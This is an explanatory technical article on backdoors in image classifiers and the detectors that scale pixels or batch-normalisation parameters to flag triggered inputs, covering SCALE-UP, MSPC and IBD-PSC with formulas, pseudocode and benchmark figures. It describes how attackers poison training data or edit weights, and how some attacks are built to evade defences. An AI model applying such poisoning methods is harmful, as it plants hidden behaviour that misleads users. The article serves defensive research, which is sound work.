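# Scaling Model Parameters to Detect Backdoored Inputs: How the Defences Work and Where They Fail

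## Backdoors, batch normalisation and filters for suspicious inputs

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. For example, a backdoored image classifier may recognise cats, ships and lorries as well as any other classifier but label every picture with a small square in the corner as an aeroplane. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack in *BadNets* and argued that anyone who outsources training or downloads a finished model runs this risk. They photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and their backdoored model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

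Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the buyer of a model measures its accuracy on clean inputs, which don't contain the trigger. In Gu and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiments, planting a backdoor raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17%, and sometimes lowered it.

One response is to leave the model alone and check each input as it arrives. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) does this by multiplying some of the model's parameters by a factor above 1, which can separate triggered from clean inputs.

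### How an attacker plants a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker takes 5,000 of the training images, stamps a 3 by 3 black-and-white patch in the lower right corner of each, covering nine of its 1,024 pixels, and changes their labels to class 0, aeroplane. Someone else then trains a model on the altered collection in the usual way. Hou and colleagues ran this attack on ResNet-18, a common image network. The resulting model classified 92.9% of clean test images correctly and labelled almost every patched one as an aeroplane.

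The model learns to use the patch because nothing else in those 5,000 images explains their labels. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, point out that training gives most weight to the examples a model gets wrong. The model keeps getting a frog labelled "aeroplane" wrong until it uses the patch. When they put the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class (the class to which the backdoor sends triggered inputs), the attack mostly failed, because the model could fit those images from their ordinary content and training did little to make it use the trigger.

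An attacker may need far fewer than 5,000 images. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 poisoned images to a face-recognition training set of some 600,000 and reached an attack success rate above 90%. Their attacker didn't know the model or the rest of the training data.

An attacker who runs the training as well as poisoning the data has more control over how the model responds to the trigger. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) changed the training procedure so that their model reacts to one exact distortion of the image and ignores similar ones, which made the backdoor harder for existing defences to find.

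An attacker can also insert a backdoor by editing the weights of a finished model, which leaves no poisoned training set to inspect. In *Subnet Replacement*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2021) replace a very narrow part of a clean network with one that responds strongly to the trigger. A later version of the attack, in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021), does not need gradient information from the victim's model.

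### Where triggered inputs go, and what triggers look like

The CIFAR-10 example is an all-to-one attack, in which the model assigns every triggered input to the same class. In an all-to-all attack, each source class has its own target, usually the next class in the list, so the model labels a patched cat as a deer and a patched deer as a dog. The model has to recognise the cat before it can mislabel it. An untargeted attack sends triggered inputs to random wrong classes, so the attacker causes errors but doesn't control which class the model predicts.

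Gu and colleagues already had all of these working in 2017. Their all-to-all backdoor made the network give over 99% of triggered digits the intended wrong label, and their random-target backdoor cut accuracy on triggered traffic signs to 1.3%.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model gives the attacker's chosen label. For an all-to-one attack, Turner and colleagues count only test images from outside the target class, because if the target is "aeroplane", a correctly labelled aeroplane is not evidence that the patch works.

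Nine attacks recur in tests of these detectors.

- BadNets: a small solid patch in a fixed place, like the 3 by 3 square above or a sticker on a road sign.
- Blend: a picture as large as the image itself, such as a cartoon character or random noise, showing faintly through it. This is the attack of Chen and colleagues.
- WaNet: a slight, smooth warp of the whole image, as if someone had printed it on rubber and pulled. People shown the warped images took 38.6% of them for genuine, against 8.7% for images with a patch.
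- BATT: an ordinary rotation or shift. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BATT*, turn the image by 16 degrees or move it six pixels to the right, and add nothing to it.
- ISSBA: invisible noise over the whole image, different for every image, from Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*.
- Label-consistent: a small black-and-white pattern in one corner or all four, sometimes faint. The poisoned training images keep labels that look correct to a person.
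- TaCT: a visible patch that works only on images from chosen source classes. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, got 97% of triggered images from the source class into the target class, and only 12.1% of those from other classes.
- Adap-Patch: several different small patches, faint in the training data and fully opaque at test time. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed it so that triggered and clean images look alike in the model's internal representation.
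- SRA: whatever pattern the attacker built the replacement part of the network to detect. What sets this attack apart is the direct edit to the weights.

The literature is inconsistent about what access each attack requires. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) associates input-specific triggers with access to the training algorithm, and treats fixed patterns as the more realistic threat, especially from an insider. ISSBA is an exception, since Li and colleagues altered only training images. Hou and colleagues describe BATT both as a data-only attack and as one that needs control of training. Its inventors call it data-only, which is correct but incomplete, because their attacker also applies small random rotations or shifts to all the remaining clean training images, and this takes much more access than adding 50 photographs.

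### Batch normalisation and confidence

An image network such as ResNet-18 is a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer produces a set of maps, or channels, and each channel records how strongly one visual pattern appears at each place in the image. Batch normalisation (BN) usually follows the convolution and brings every channel to a common scale. It turns a value *a* in a channel into

b = γ · (a − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

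Here μ is the channel's mean, σ is its standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a channel has mean 5 and standard deviation 2, a value of 7 standardises to 1. With γ = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the layer then outputs 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.9.

Training adjusts the scale γ and the shift β by gradient descent, like any other weights. The layer instead computes μ and σ from each training batch of images and keeps running averages of them. Once the model is in use, the layer applies those stored averages, so the result for one image does not depend on the other images in its batch. The parameter-scaling detectors multiply γ and β and leave the stored averages unchanged. Hou and colleagues chose BN layers because almost every advanced network has them; their ResNet-18 has twenty.

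At the far end of the network, the last layer gives each class a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

p(class c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all classes. With three classes, cat, dog and ship, and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities come to 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The confidence of a model in a class is this number. It always belongs to a named class, and one can go on reading the confidence in "cat" after some change to the model has made "dog" the winner. High confidence is no sign of a correct answer, as the stop sign with the Post-it note showed.

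### What the defender has to work with

Hou and colleagues assume the defender has downloaded a suspicious model from a third party. The defender has full access to the model, including its parameters, and a small set of clean images (100 in their experiments), but lacks the computing power to remove a backdoor by retraining. The filter also has to be fast, because it runs every time somebody uses the model.

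Other defenders have less access to the model. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) considers a customer who rents a model over the internet and receives only a label for each image, with no confidence score. This customer has no access to γ or β. Full access is usually called white-box, and query-only access is called black-box.

Input-level detection checks each input for a trigger at test time. Guo and colleagues compare it to a firewall. Unlike the two better-known lines of defence, it changes neither the training data nor the deployed model.

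Cleaning data means finding the poisoned images in a training set and removing them. The buyer of a finished model normally has no training set to clean. Cleaning can fail even when the data is available. Qi and colleagues ran four cleaning methods against Adap-Patch; three removed none of the mislabelled triggered images, and the fourth removed 10%.

Repairing a model means altering its weights until the backdoor stops working, for example by fine-tuning on clean images or pruning neurons. Hou and colleagues argue against repair because of the resources it requires, but a defender with full access and 100 clean images could probably manage a short round of fine-tuning. Unreliability is probably the better argument. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with the BATT backdoor for 30 epochs (30 passes through the tuning data) and barely reduced the attack success rate. Neural attention distillation,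 a more elaborate method, reduced the success rate of BadNets to 0.21% but left both forms of BATT at 99.99%.

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their filter leaves the backdoor in the model and recovers neither the trigger nor the true class of a flagged image. The defender can only refuse the image or pass it to a person, so an honest user whose image is flagged by mistake gets no answer from the model.

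Filters also rest on assumptions about triggers. STRIP, an older method, overlays other images on the suspect one and flags it if the prediction hardly changes. Li and colleagues observe that this works only if every poisoned image has the same trigger, so they built ISSBA, an attack that uses a different trigger for each image.

### How to score a detector

A detector of this kind scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Suppose it examines four triggered and ten clean images, with a threshold of 0.9. The triggered images score 0.99, 0.97, 0.93 and 0.60. Three of the clean images score 0.95, 0.91 and 0.70, and the other seven score below 0.5.

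The detector flags five images, three of them triggered. The true positive rate is the share of triggered inputs that it catches, here three of four, or 0.75. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it wrongly flags, here two of ten, or 0.20. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really carry a trigger, three of five, or 0.60. The F1 score combines precision with the true positive rate as their harmonic mean:

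F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

All these figures change with the threshold, but AUROC does not depend on any one threshold. It is the probability that a random triggered input scores above a random clean one. The example has 40 pairs of a triggered and a clean image. The triggered images at 0.99 and 0.97 score above all ten clean images, the one at 0.93 scores above nine, and the one at 0.60 scores above seven. The triggered image therefore scores higher in 36 of the 40 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. Random scoring would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank clean inputs as more suspicious than triggered ones.

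Unlike AUROC, F1 also depends on the share of test inputs that are triggered. If 1,000 clean images replace the ten, with scores spread in the same proportions, AUROC stays at 0.90. The detector still catches three triggered inputs but now raises 200 false alarms, and F1 falls to about 0.03. A deployed model presumably receives far more clean images than triggered ones, so the false positive rate deserves at least as much attention as F1 or AUROC.

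## The forerunner: scaling the pixels of the input

Guo and colleagues built the detector SCALE-UP for customers who can see only a model's labels. It brightens an image repeatedly by scaling up its pixel values and counts how often the label stays the same. A label that rarely changes suggests that the image contains a trigger.

The idea of scaling pixels came from an earlier finding that raising a patch trigger's pixel values does not weaken the attack and sometimes strengthens it. A defender doesn't know which pixels belong to the trigger, so Guo and colleagues multiplied all of them. They first tried this on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and ISSBA. In a model without a backdoor, confidence in the original label fell for every kind of image as the pixel values grew. In the backdoored models, it fell for clean images but stayed fairly level for triggered ones. They named this effect scaled prediction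 consistency.

### The score, with one image worked through

Pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). SCALE-UP multiplies every value in the image *x* by a factor *n* and clips the result, so that anything above 1 becomes 1. The factors are 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. If C(x) is the label that the model gives to *x*, the score is

SPC(x) = (number of factors n for which C(n·x) = C(x)) / (number of factors)

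The detector flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold T. With five factors, the score can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so the defender can't tune the threshold finely.

For example, suppose the pixels of a clean picture of a dark cat on grass are multiplied by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. A fur pixel of 0.08 becomes 0.24, 0.40, 0.56, 0.72 and 0.88. A grass pixel of 0.30 becomes 0.90 at factor 3 and is capped at 1 at the other factors. At factor 11, the picture shows a pale cat on a white background. If the model labels the picture "cat" at factor 3, "frog" at 5 and "bird" at 7, 9 and 11, one of the five labels matches the original, so the score is 0.2.

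With the black-and-white patch stamped in the corner, the model classifies the picture as an aeroplane. Scaling leaves the patch's black cells at 0 and its white cells at 1, so the black cells still stand out after the grass has turned white. If the model predicts "aeroplane" at every factor except 11, the score is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the defence accepts the first picture and rejects the stamped one.

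Clean images from some classes keep their predicted labels under scaling more than those from others, which causes false alarms. Guo and colleagues therefore offer a variant for a defender who has some clean images of each class (100 in their experiments). It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the score (SPC) for each class, and corrects a new image's score according to its predicted label. The printed formula is SPC − μ/σ, with a further adjustment to bring the two terms to the same level, whereas the usual standardisation would be (SPC − μ)/σ. Using the clean data raised average AUROC over six attacks only slightly, from 0.928 to 0.933 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.905 to 0.909 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

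SCALE-UP's results were good for 2023. On CIFAR-10, it reached AUROCs of 0.918 against WaNet and 0.945 against ISSBA without any clean data, while STRIP was at chance against both. When Guo and colleagues added random noise of growing strength instead of multiplying the pixels, AUROC fell to 0.497 on WaNet and 0.421 on ISSBA, so the detection depends on the multiplication and not just on disturbing the image. The check adds about 5% to prediction time if all the scaled copies go through the model in one batch.

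### The theoretical argument

In slides for their conference talk, Guo and colleagues gave the intuition that a network responds more linearly to the trigger than to ordinary features. Their theorem concerns a simpler stand-in for the network, kernel regression. Here every training image votes for its own label, and its vote on an input *x* has the weight

K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−c · ‖x − xᵢ‖²), with c > 0

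so near images count for more than distant ones. The theorem states that as the number of triggered training images approaches the number of clean ones, the model gives a triggered input the target label after multiplication by any n ≥ 1.

The proof pairs each clean training image with a copy that carries the trigger. Outside the trigger area the two are identical, so they are equally far from the scaled input. Inside it, take one pixel with trigger value *t*. The scaled input has the value *nt* there, the triggered copy has *t*, and the clean image has some value *xᵢ*. With δ = t − xᵢ, the clean image's squared distance exceeds that of the triggered copy by

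(nt − xᵢ)² − (nt − t)² = δ² + 2(n − 1)δt

Guo and colleagues assume that δt averages about zero. The remaining term, δ², is positive, so the triggered copies are nearer and account for at least half of the vote.

The argument requires half the training set to be poisoned, but only 5 to 10% was poisoned in the experiments. Guo and colleagues say that a network that overfits its triggered images will behave the same way, but the proof doesn't cover that case. The assumption about δt can also fail. For a trigger pixel of 0.3, an image pixel of 0.8 and n = 3, δ² is 0.25 and the other term is −0.6, so the clean image is nearer at that pixel. A pure white trigger avoids this problem because δ is then never negative.

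Two omissions in the proof matter more for the detector. The proof leaves out clipping, so at n = 11 it allows pixel values as high as 11, which the real detector clips to 1. It also covers only triggered inputs, so it does not show that clean images lose their labels when scaled, which the detector needs in order to tell the two apart.

### What clipping does to the picture

Hou and colleagues describe two failures that follow from the ceiling on pixel values. Pixels that are already black or white don't change at any factor, so a clean image made largely of them keeps its label and looks like a triggered one. Bright triggers can also vanish, because a white square is at the ceiling from the start and blends into its surroundings as they turn white.

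Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, found the same two problems by looking at individual misjudged images. In one CIFAR-10 example, the Blend trigger had practically disappeared at a factor of 7. Blend is so exposed because even a small factor can erase its trigger from a pixel. Their version mixes 80% of the image with 20% of the trigger picture, so where the image has a value of 0.5, the mixture lies between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on the trigger. Multiplying by 3 pushes that whole range above 1, where every value is clipped to 1 and the trigger no longer makes a difference.

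False alarms on clean images usually came from dark objects, because they keep their shape at high scaling factors. Some other images washed out entirely but kept their label. In another, the cat had vanished but a yellow patch remained, and the model still classified the image as a cat. When Pal and colleagues pasted the patch onto a plain black image, the model classified that as a cat too. The model had learned a shortcut of its own, which looks much like a backdoor under scaling.

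Hou and colleagues responded by multiplying the model's parameters, which, unlike pixel values, have no upper limit. Pal and colleagues still scaled pixels, but tried to scale only the right ones.

### Learning which pixels to scale

Pal and colleagues' method, masked scaled prediction consistency (MSPC), has a different purpose from SCALE-UP. It is meant to find triggered images in a training set when the defender can train a model on that set but has no clean images and no basis for choosing a threshold.

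It changes the image in two ways before scaling. First, it subtracts τ = 0.1 from every pixel, so the trigger can be scaled further before its pixels reach the maximum of 1. A pixel of 0.3 would reach 1 at a factor of 3.3, but after the shift it reaches 1 at a factor of 5. Second, it multiplies the image by a mask *m*, a single grid of weights between 0 and 1 for the whole dataset, which ideally keeps the trigger area and blanks out the rest. It then scales the result by each whole number from 2 to 12. Each factor counts as 1 if the scaled, masked image keeps the label of the original and −1 if it doesn't, and the score is the average of these eleven values. An image counts as triggered if its score is above 0, which means that the label stayed the same for at least six of the eleven factors.

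The difficulty is that finding the mask requires knowing which images are triggered, and finding those images requires the mask. MSPC alternates between the two:

1. Start with a mask of ones, which hides nothing.
2. Score every training image and list those above 0 as suspects.
3. Adjust the mask by gradient descent so that, for the suspects, the model's class probabilities on the scaled, masked image stay close to those on the original. A penalty on the total weight of the mask keeps it small.
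4. Return to step 2 with the new mask. On CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues ran four rounds.

The alternation works even when the first list is bad, which is a little surprising. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by Blend, plain scaling at a threshold of 0.5 caught 12.7% of the triggered images and flagged 18.3% of the clean ones. By that measure, more than nine in ten images on the first list would be clean, although the shift by τ may improve the list. Pal and colleagues call the alternation a compromise that gave satisfactory results, and their AUROC scores on CIFAR-10, shown in the table, support this.

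| Attack | Plain scaling | MSPC |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.832 | 0.951 |
| Blend | 0.503 | 0.953 |
| Label-consistent | 0.925 | 0.954 |
| WaNet | 0.726 | 0.933 |
| Adaptive-Blend (0.3% poisoned) | 0.331 | 0.905 |
| DFST | 0.352 | 0.575 |
| Average of all eight attacks | 0.656 | 0.894 |

Adaptive-Blend is related to Adap-Patch but uses a blended picture as its trigger. MSPC's clear failure was on DFST, which restyles the whole image to look like a sunrise and so probably leaves little for a pixel-selecting mask to select. STRIP beat MSPC on six of the eight attacks, but it needs clean images and did very badly on Adaptive-Blend.

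On CIFAR-10, the automatic threshold found every image triggered by BadNets but also discarded 15.6% of the clean ones, about 7,000 photographs. The accuracy of a model retrained on the remainder fell from 88.4% to 81.4%. On the two larger datasets, the false positive rate was below 1%. Even when the defence misses only a few triggered images, the backdoor can survive retraining. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, MSPC found 93.5% of the Blend images, but the retrained model still had an attack success rate of 89%.

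Hou and colleagues later reran MSPC and got a similar score on BadNets (0.980), but only 0.747 on WaNet. They suspect the WaNet score was lower because they used WaNet's special training procedure, while Pal and colleagues only altered the data.

### What later tests found

SCALE-UP's published scores haven't held up well in other tests. On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues measured 0.962 for BadNets and 0.942 for ISSBA, close to the published figures, but 0.672 for WaNet and 0.644 for Blend. On 200 ImageNet classes, WaNet fell to 0.563 and Blend to 0.531.

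They also counted false alarms by class. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP flagged 54% to 94% of clean images from the target class, compared with 19% to 29% of those from the other classes.

A possible reason comes from *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which tested backdoored networks with dropout, switching off a random share of the neurons. In the BadNets and WaNet models trained on CIFAR-10, almost all the clean images that changed label moved to the target class. If pixel scaling pushes images the same way, a clean image from the target class would keep its label however badly the scaling damages it.

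The same group tried to combine dropout with input scaling. They multiplied the pixels by 3, ran each image through the network repeatedly with dropout on, and measured how much the confidence in the top class varied. They expected scaling to destroy the ordinary features but leave the trigger intact, so that confidence would vary much less for triggered images than for clean ones. Scaling did make confidence vary more for clean images under most attacks. However, the gap between clean and triggered images shrank under WaNet and was slight under the label-consistent and Adaptive-Blend attacks. They also could not see how to choose the scaling factor without knowing the attack, so they abandoned the combination and used dropout alone. They considered scaling unreliable because clean and trigger features can both survive it, or both disappear.

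Their retests of plain scaling also show how much the results depend on the set-up. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by Blend, they caught 97.9% of the triggered images. Pal and colleagues caught 12.8% with the same dataset, network, poisoning rate and blending strength. The triggers may explain part of the difference, since one group blended in a cartoon and the other a random pattern. The thresholds may also have differed.

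Guo and colleagues warned that SCALE-UP might fail on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They suspected that networks overfit the clean images in such a simple dataset, which makes predictions on clean images as stable as those on triggered ones. *TED++* (2025) supports this warning, reporting that SCALE-UP's AUROC on GTSRB averaged 0.60 over nine attacks and ranged from 0.21 to 0.90. SCALE-UP also performs worse when classes are unequal in size. In *RPP* (2026), it caught every BadNets image and flagged 19.3% of clean images when the classes were balanced. At an imbalance ratio of 10, it caught 95.9% of BadNets images and flagged 84.3% of clean ones.

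SCALE-UP fails most clearly on audio. In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied it to a speaker-recognition model by making recordings 1.2 to 2 times louder, and its average AUROC over seven attacks was 0.50. Audio systems commonly normalise each recording before the model receives it, which cancels the change in volume, so both clean and triggered recordings keep their labels. The same detector scored above 0.98 on a speaker-verification model without normalisation.

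## The parameter-scaling detector step by step

IBD-PSC scales γ and β in the model's BN layers, whereas SCALE-UP scales the image. IBD-PSC then measures the altered model's confidence in the label the original model predicted.

### The observation behind the method

Hou and colleagues first trained three backdoored ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images poisoned. They used BadNets for one model, WaNet for another and the rotation form of BATT for the third. Each attack succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images.

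They multiplied γ and β by 1.5 in the last BN layer, then in the last two, then in the last three, and so on back towards the input. At each step they ran 2,000 test images through the altered model and averaged its confidence in the labels the unaltered model had given.

As they amplified more layers, this average fell on clean images but hardly changed on triggered ones. They saw this in all three models and named the effect parameter-oriented scaling consistency (PSC).

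In a test on a model without a backdoor, the average also fell, at almost the same rate for clean and triggered images. A patch, warp or rotation therefore does not make a label stable unless the model has learned it as a trigger.

The experiment used only one dataset, one network design and one poisoning rate. A detector has to judge one image at a time, but the experiment reported averages, which can stay high while a minority of triggered images lose their label.

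### The algorithm

The defender prepares once for each model by finding how many layers to amplify. Hou and colleagues do this with 100 clean images whose labels are known. The defender amplifies the last BN layer and counts how many of the images the altered model gets wrong, then repeats this with the last two BN layers, the last three and so on. The search stops at the smallest number of layers, *k*, for which the error rate exceeds 60%.

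The defender then makes five altered copies of the model, with the last k, k+1, k+2, k+3 and k+4 BN layers amplified respectively. None of this requires training or an example of a triggered image.

To check an input, the defender runs it through the original model and notes the predicted label. The defender then runs the input through each of the five copies and averages their confidence in that label. This average is the PSC value, and the defender flags the input if the value exceeds 0.9.

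```
PREPARE (once per model)
  given: model F with L BN layers; 100 labelled clean images
  for k = 1, 2, ..., L:
      A = copy of F with gamma and beta multiplied by 1.5
          in the last k BN layers
      if A misclassifies more than 60% of the clean images:
          stop the search
  for i = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4:
      M[i] = copy of F with the last k+i BN layers amplified

CHECK (for each input x)
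  label = most probable class for x according to F
  PSC   = average over i of M[i]'s confidence in label
  if PSC > 0.9:  flag x
  otherwise:     return label
```

On an ordinary backdoored ResNet-18, the search returned k = 10, so the five copies had 10 to 14 of the network's 20 BN layers amplified. The copies are deliberately bad classifiers, and the user never receives a label from them. If an input passes, the user receives the original model's label.

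The published description has two problems for anyone implementing it. First, the printed formula for the PSC value sums the confidences of all the models from 1 to k+4 amplified layers but divides by five. With k = 10, it would sum fourteen confidences and could give a "confidence" of 2.8. The accompanying text describes only the five copies from k to k+4, which must be the intended reading. Second, the algorithm has no rule for when the search for k ends too late to leave enough layers for five different copies. In a network with 20 BN layers, k must be 16 or less.

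### Two inputs worked through

Suppose k = 10 and the detector receives two images. One is a picture of a ship with the BadNets patch in the corner of the image, which the original model labels "aeroplane". The other is a clean picture of a cat, which the model labels correctly. The confidences below are invented.

| BN layers amplified | Patched ship: confidence in "aeroplane" | Clean cat: confidence in "cat" |
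|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 11 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 13 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| PSC value | 0.97 | 0.47 |

The ship's PSC value is above 0.9, so the defender flags it. The cat passes, and the user receives the label "cat". With only ten layers amplified, the two images would have had similar values, 0.99 and 0.95, but the copies with more amplified layers separate them.

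To average more than the threshold of 0.9, the five confidences must add up to more than 4.5. None can exceed 1, so each must be above 0.5. An input therefore passes if even one copy's confidence in the original label falls to 0.5 or below.

Under the 60% rule, the search stops when the copy with k amplified layers misclassifies at least 61 of the 100 clean images. If the original model classified one of these images correctly, the copy's confidence in the correct label is at most 0.5, so the image can't be flagged. The rule by itself therefore limits false alarms to 39, plus any images that the original model had already misclassified. This limit is loose, so the other four copies and the requirement for high confidence as well as the right label have to remove most of the remaining false alarms.

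### What each setting does

Hou and colleagues varied the settings one at a time on CIFAR-10, using the BadNets, WaNet and BATT attacks. They added a few more attacks when they varied the number of clean images.

| Setting | Default | Purpose | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling factor | 1.5 | Sets how strongly each chosen layer is amplified | Scores rose as the factor grew from 1, then levelled off near their maximum from 1.5 to 2 |
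| Error threshold | 60% | Decides where the search for k stops | Little effect on BadNets and WaNet between 10% and 90%; F1 on BATT fluctuated and was higher near 60% |
| Number of copies | 5 | Tests the label at several depths | No clear effect on BadNets; WaNet and BATT improved up to five copies |
| PSC threshold | 0.9 | Decides which inputs to flag | F1 was high over a wide range between 0.5 and 0.9 |
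| Clean images | 100 | Supply the error rate for the search | Stable for most attacks; F1 on SRA rose until there were 100 |

A larger scaling factor damages clean predictions sooner, so the search stops at a smaller k. The smaller k partly offsets the larger factor, which probably explains why the exact factor matters so little above 1.5. A factor of 1 would leave the model unchanged, so the PSC value would be the original model's confidence, which is usually high for clean images too.

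Factors below 1 don't work. Hou and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9, and AUROC dropped while F1 came close to zero. They also found that shrinking the parameters makes the features in the last hidden layer smaller. Smaller features generally give smaller logits, which softmax turns into nearly equal probabilities. Confidence would then fall for triggered images as well as clean ones, and almost no image would reach 0.9.

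A single copy would need just the right depth, amplifying enough to change the labels of clean images but not so much that triggered images lose theirs too. Hou and colleagues use copies at several depths to balance the two. More copies take more computation, and the scores stopped improving at five, so it made sense to use no more than that.

A hundred images give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the true rate is 60%, the measured rate will typically be off by about five percentage points. Judging by the table, this is harmless, since much larger changes in the error threshold made little difference for two of the three attacks.

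A reviewer complained that the paper has several settings and no clear method for choosing them. The researchers replied, under the heading *To AC*, that they had kept the same values for every attack and dataset, and that a clear method is not always possible. They compared the problem to choosing a learning rate.

The reviewer's concern was reasonable, because these tests require triggered images from known attacks, so a defender can't repeat them. The 60% error threshold, for instance, is based mainly on how BATT behaved. But Hou and colleagues used the same values against thirteen attacks and on three datasets, so tuning the settings to the attack being tested could explain at most a few of their results.

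The code is in THUYimingLi's *BackdoorBox*, a Python toolbox of backdoor attacks and defences. Someone who tried to reproduce the results by running its examples unchanged would be testing the detector on somewhat different backdoors. The toolbox's BadNets example poisons 5% of CIFAR-10 with a solid white square and uses class 1 as the target. The published experiments used a 10% poisoning rate, a black-and-white pattern and class 0 as the target. The toolbox also lists WaNet as an attack that only alters data, whereas Hou and colleagues count it among the attacks that control training.

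### Why the detector uses confidence and not just the label

Confidences carry more information than labels, and a defender who holds the whole model, unlike SCALE-UP's user, can read them without extra computation. A count of unchanged labels over five copies would be as coarse as SCALE-UP's score. The PSC value can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the defender can rank inputs and adjust the threshold much more finely.

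The difference matters most for clean images that keep their label by a small margin. Suppose all five copies label a clean picture "deer", but each with a confidence of only 0.6. Judged by label alone, the picture would look triggered because the copies agree. Its PSC value is 0.6, so it passes as clean.

Hou and colleagues built a version of their detector that uses only labels and compared the false positive rates under eight attacks, counting clean images from the target class separately from other clean images. Some of the results follow.

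| Attack | Target class: labels only | Target class: confidence | Other classes: labels only | Other classes: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.4% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 1.9% |
| ISSBA | 20.9% | 17.2% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| WaNet | 81.4% | 69.2% | 10.1% | 8.2% |
| SRA | 0.6% | 0.5% | 10.5% | 10.1% |

The confidence rule gave fewer false alarms than the label rule in all sixteen comparisons, although the gain ranged from large (BadNets) to negligible (SRA). The direction of the result is to be expected, because the confidence rule can never raise more false alarms than the label rule if both use the same threshold. A PSC value above 0.9 requires all five copies to have a confidence above 0.5 in the original label, and a class with more than half of the probability is always the predicted class. So any image that the confidence rule flags has also kept its label in all five copies, and the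 label rule flags it too.

By the same reasoning, the stricter rule can never catch more triggered images either. The comparison covers only false alarms, so it doesn't show how many more triggered images the stricter rule misses. That number can't be large for most attacks, because the confidence rule on its own has high F1 scores, which it couldn't have if it missed many triggered images.

### Why later layers do not undo the scaling

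During training, the next BN layer would cancel the previous one's amplification, but a model in use normalises with stored statistics, so the amplification is not cancelled.

Amplifying γ and β together multiplies the whole output of a BN layer by 1.5:

1.5γ · (a − μ)/σ + 1.5β = 1.5 · b

The channel from the introduction has a mean of 5, a standard deviation of 2, γ = 0.8 and β = 0.1. Ignoring the small constant ε, a value of 7 originally gave 0.9. Multiplying both γ and β by 1.5 raises this to 1.2 × 1 + 0.15 = 1.35.

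After BN, the signal usually passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and then through the next convolution, which computes weighted sums. Multiplying the input to either operation by 1.5 also multiplies its output by 1.5, so the next BN layer receives 1.5*a* instead of *a*.

In training, the layer would compute the mean and standard deviation from the amplified batch. Both would be 1.5 times as large as before, and the factor would cancel:

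(1.5a − 1.5μ) / (1.5σ) = (a − μ)/σ

During inference, μ and σ keep their stored values, and the layer computes (1.5a − μ)/σ. Hou and colleagues write their formula with the statistics of the current batch and don't mention the stored ones. If applied literally, their formula would make each BN layer cancel the amplification before it. A defender who mistakenly runs the copies in training mode would get nearly the same cancellation.

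*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements by language models, works out what a BN layer with fixed statistics does to a scaled signal. In the notation used here, if the signal grows by a factor *g*, then

BN(g · a) = BN(a) + (g − 1) · γ · a/σ

The layer gives its old output plus an extra term that grows with the signal. Suppose the channel above sits in the next layer and receives 10.5 instead of 7. Its output rises from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 7/2 = 2.3. If the defender amplifies this layer as well, the output becomes 3.45.

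### How much the signal grows over ten layers

In the simplest case, the network is a plain chain and every stored mean and shift is zero. Each amplified layer then multiplies the signal by 1.5, so ten of them multiply it by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. In a real network, the factor differs for several reasons.

Stored means and shifts make the growth uneven. In the last example, the output grew from 0.9 to 3.45, a factor of 3.8, although two amplified layers should have multiplied it by only 2.25. With a stored mean of −5 and an incoming value of −3, the same channel also outputs 0.9 before amplification. Amplifying the previous layer changes the incoming value to −4.5, which is closer to the mean, so the output falls to 0.3. The channel's own amplification then raises it to 0.45, half the original 0.9.

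Some channels switch on or off altogether. With the original mean of 5, an incoming value of 4 gives −0.3, which the ReLU turns into zero. If the value grows to 6, the output is 0.5, so the next layer receives a signal from a channel that previously output zero.

One can see the general pattern by splitting the BN formula into a part that depends on the image and a part that doesn't:

BN(a) = γa/σ + (β − γμ/σ)

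The bracket is the same for every image. As long as the same channels stay active, the signal that enters a chain of ten amplified layers grows about 58 times. The bracket in the first layer is also multiplied ten times, but the bracket in the last layer is multiplied only once, by 1.5. Amplification therefore changes the balance between what comes from the image and what the network adds to every image.

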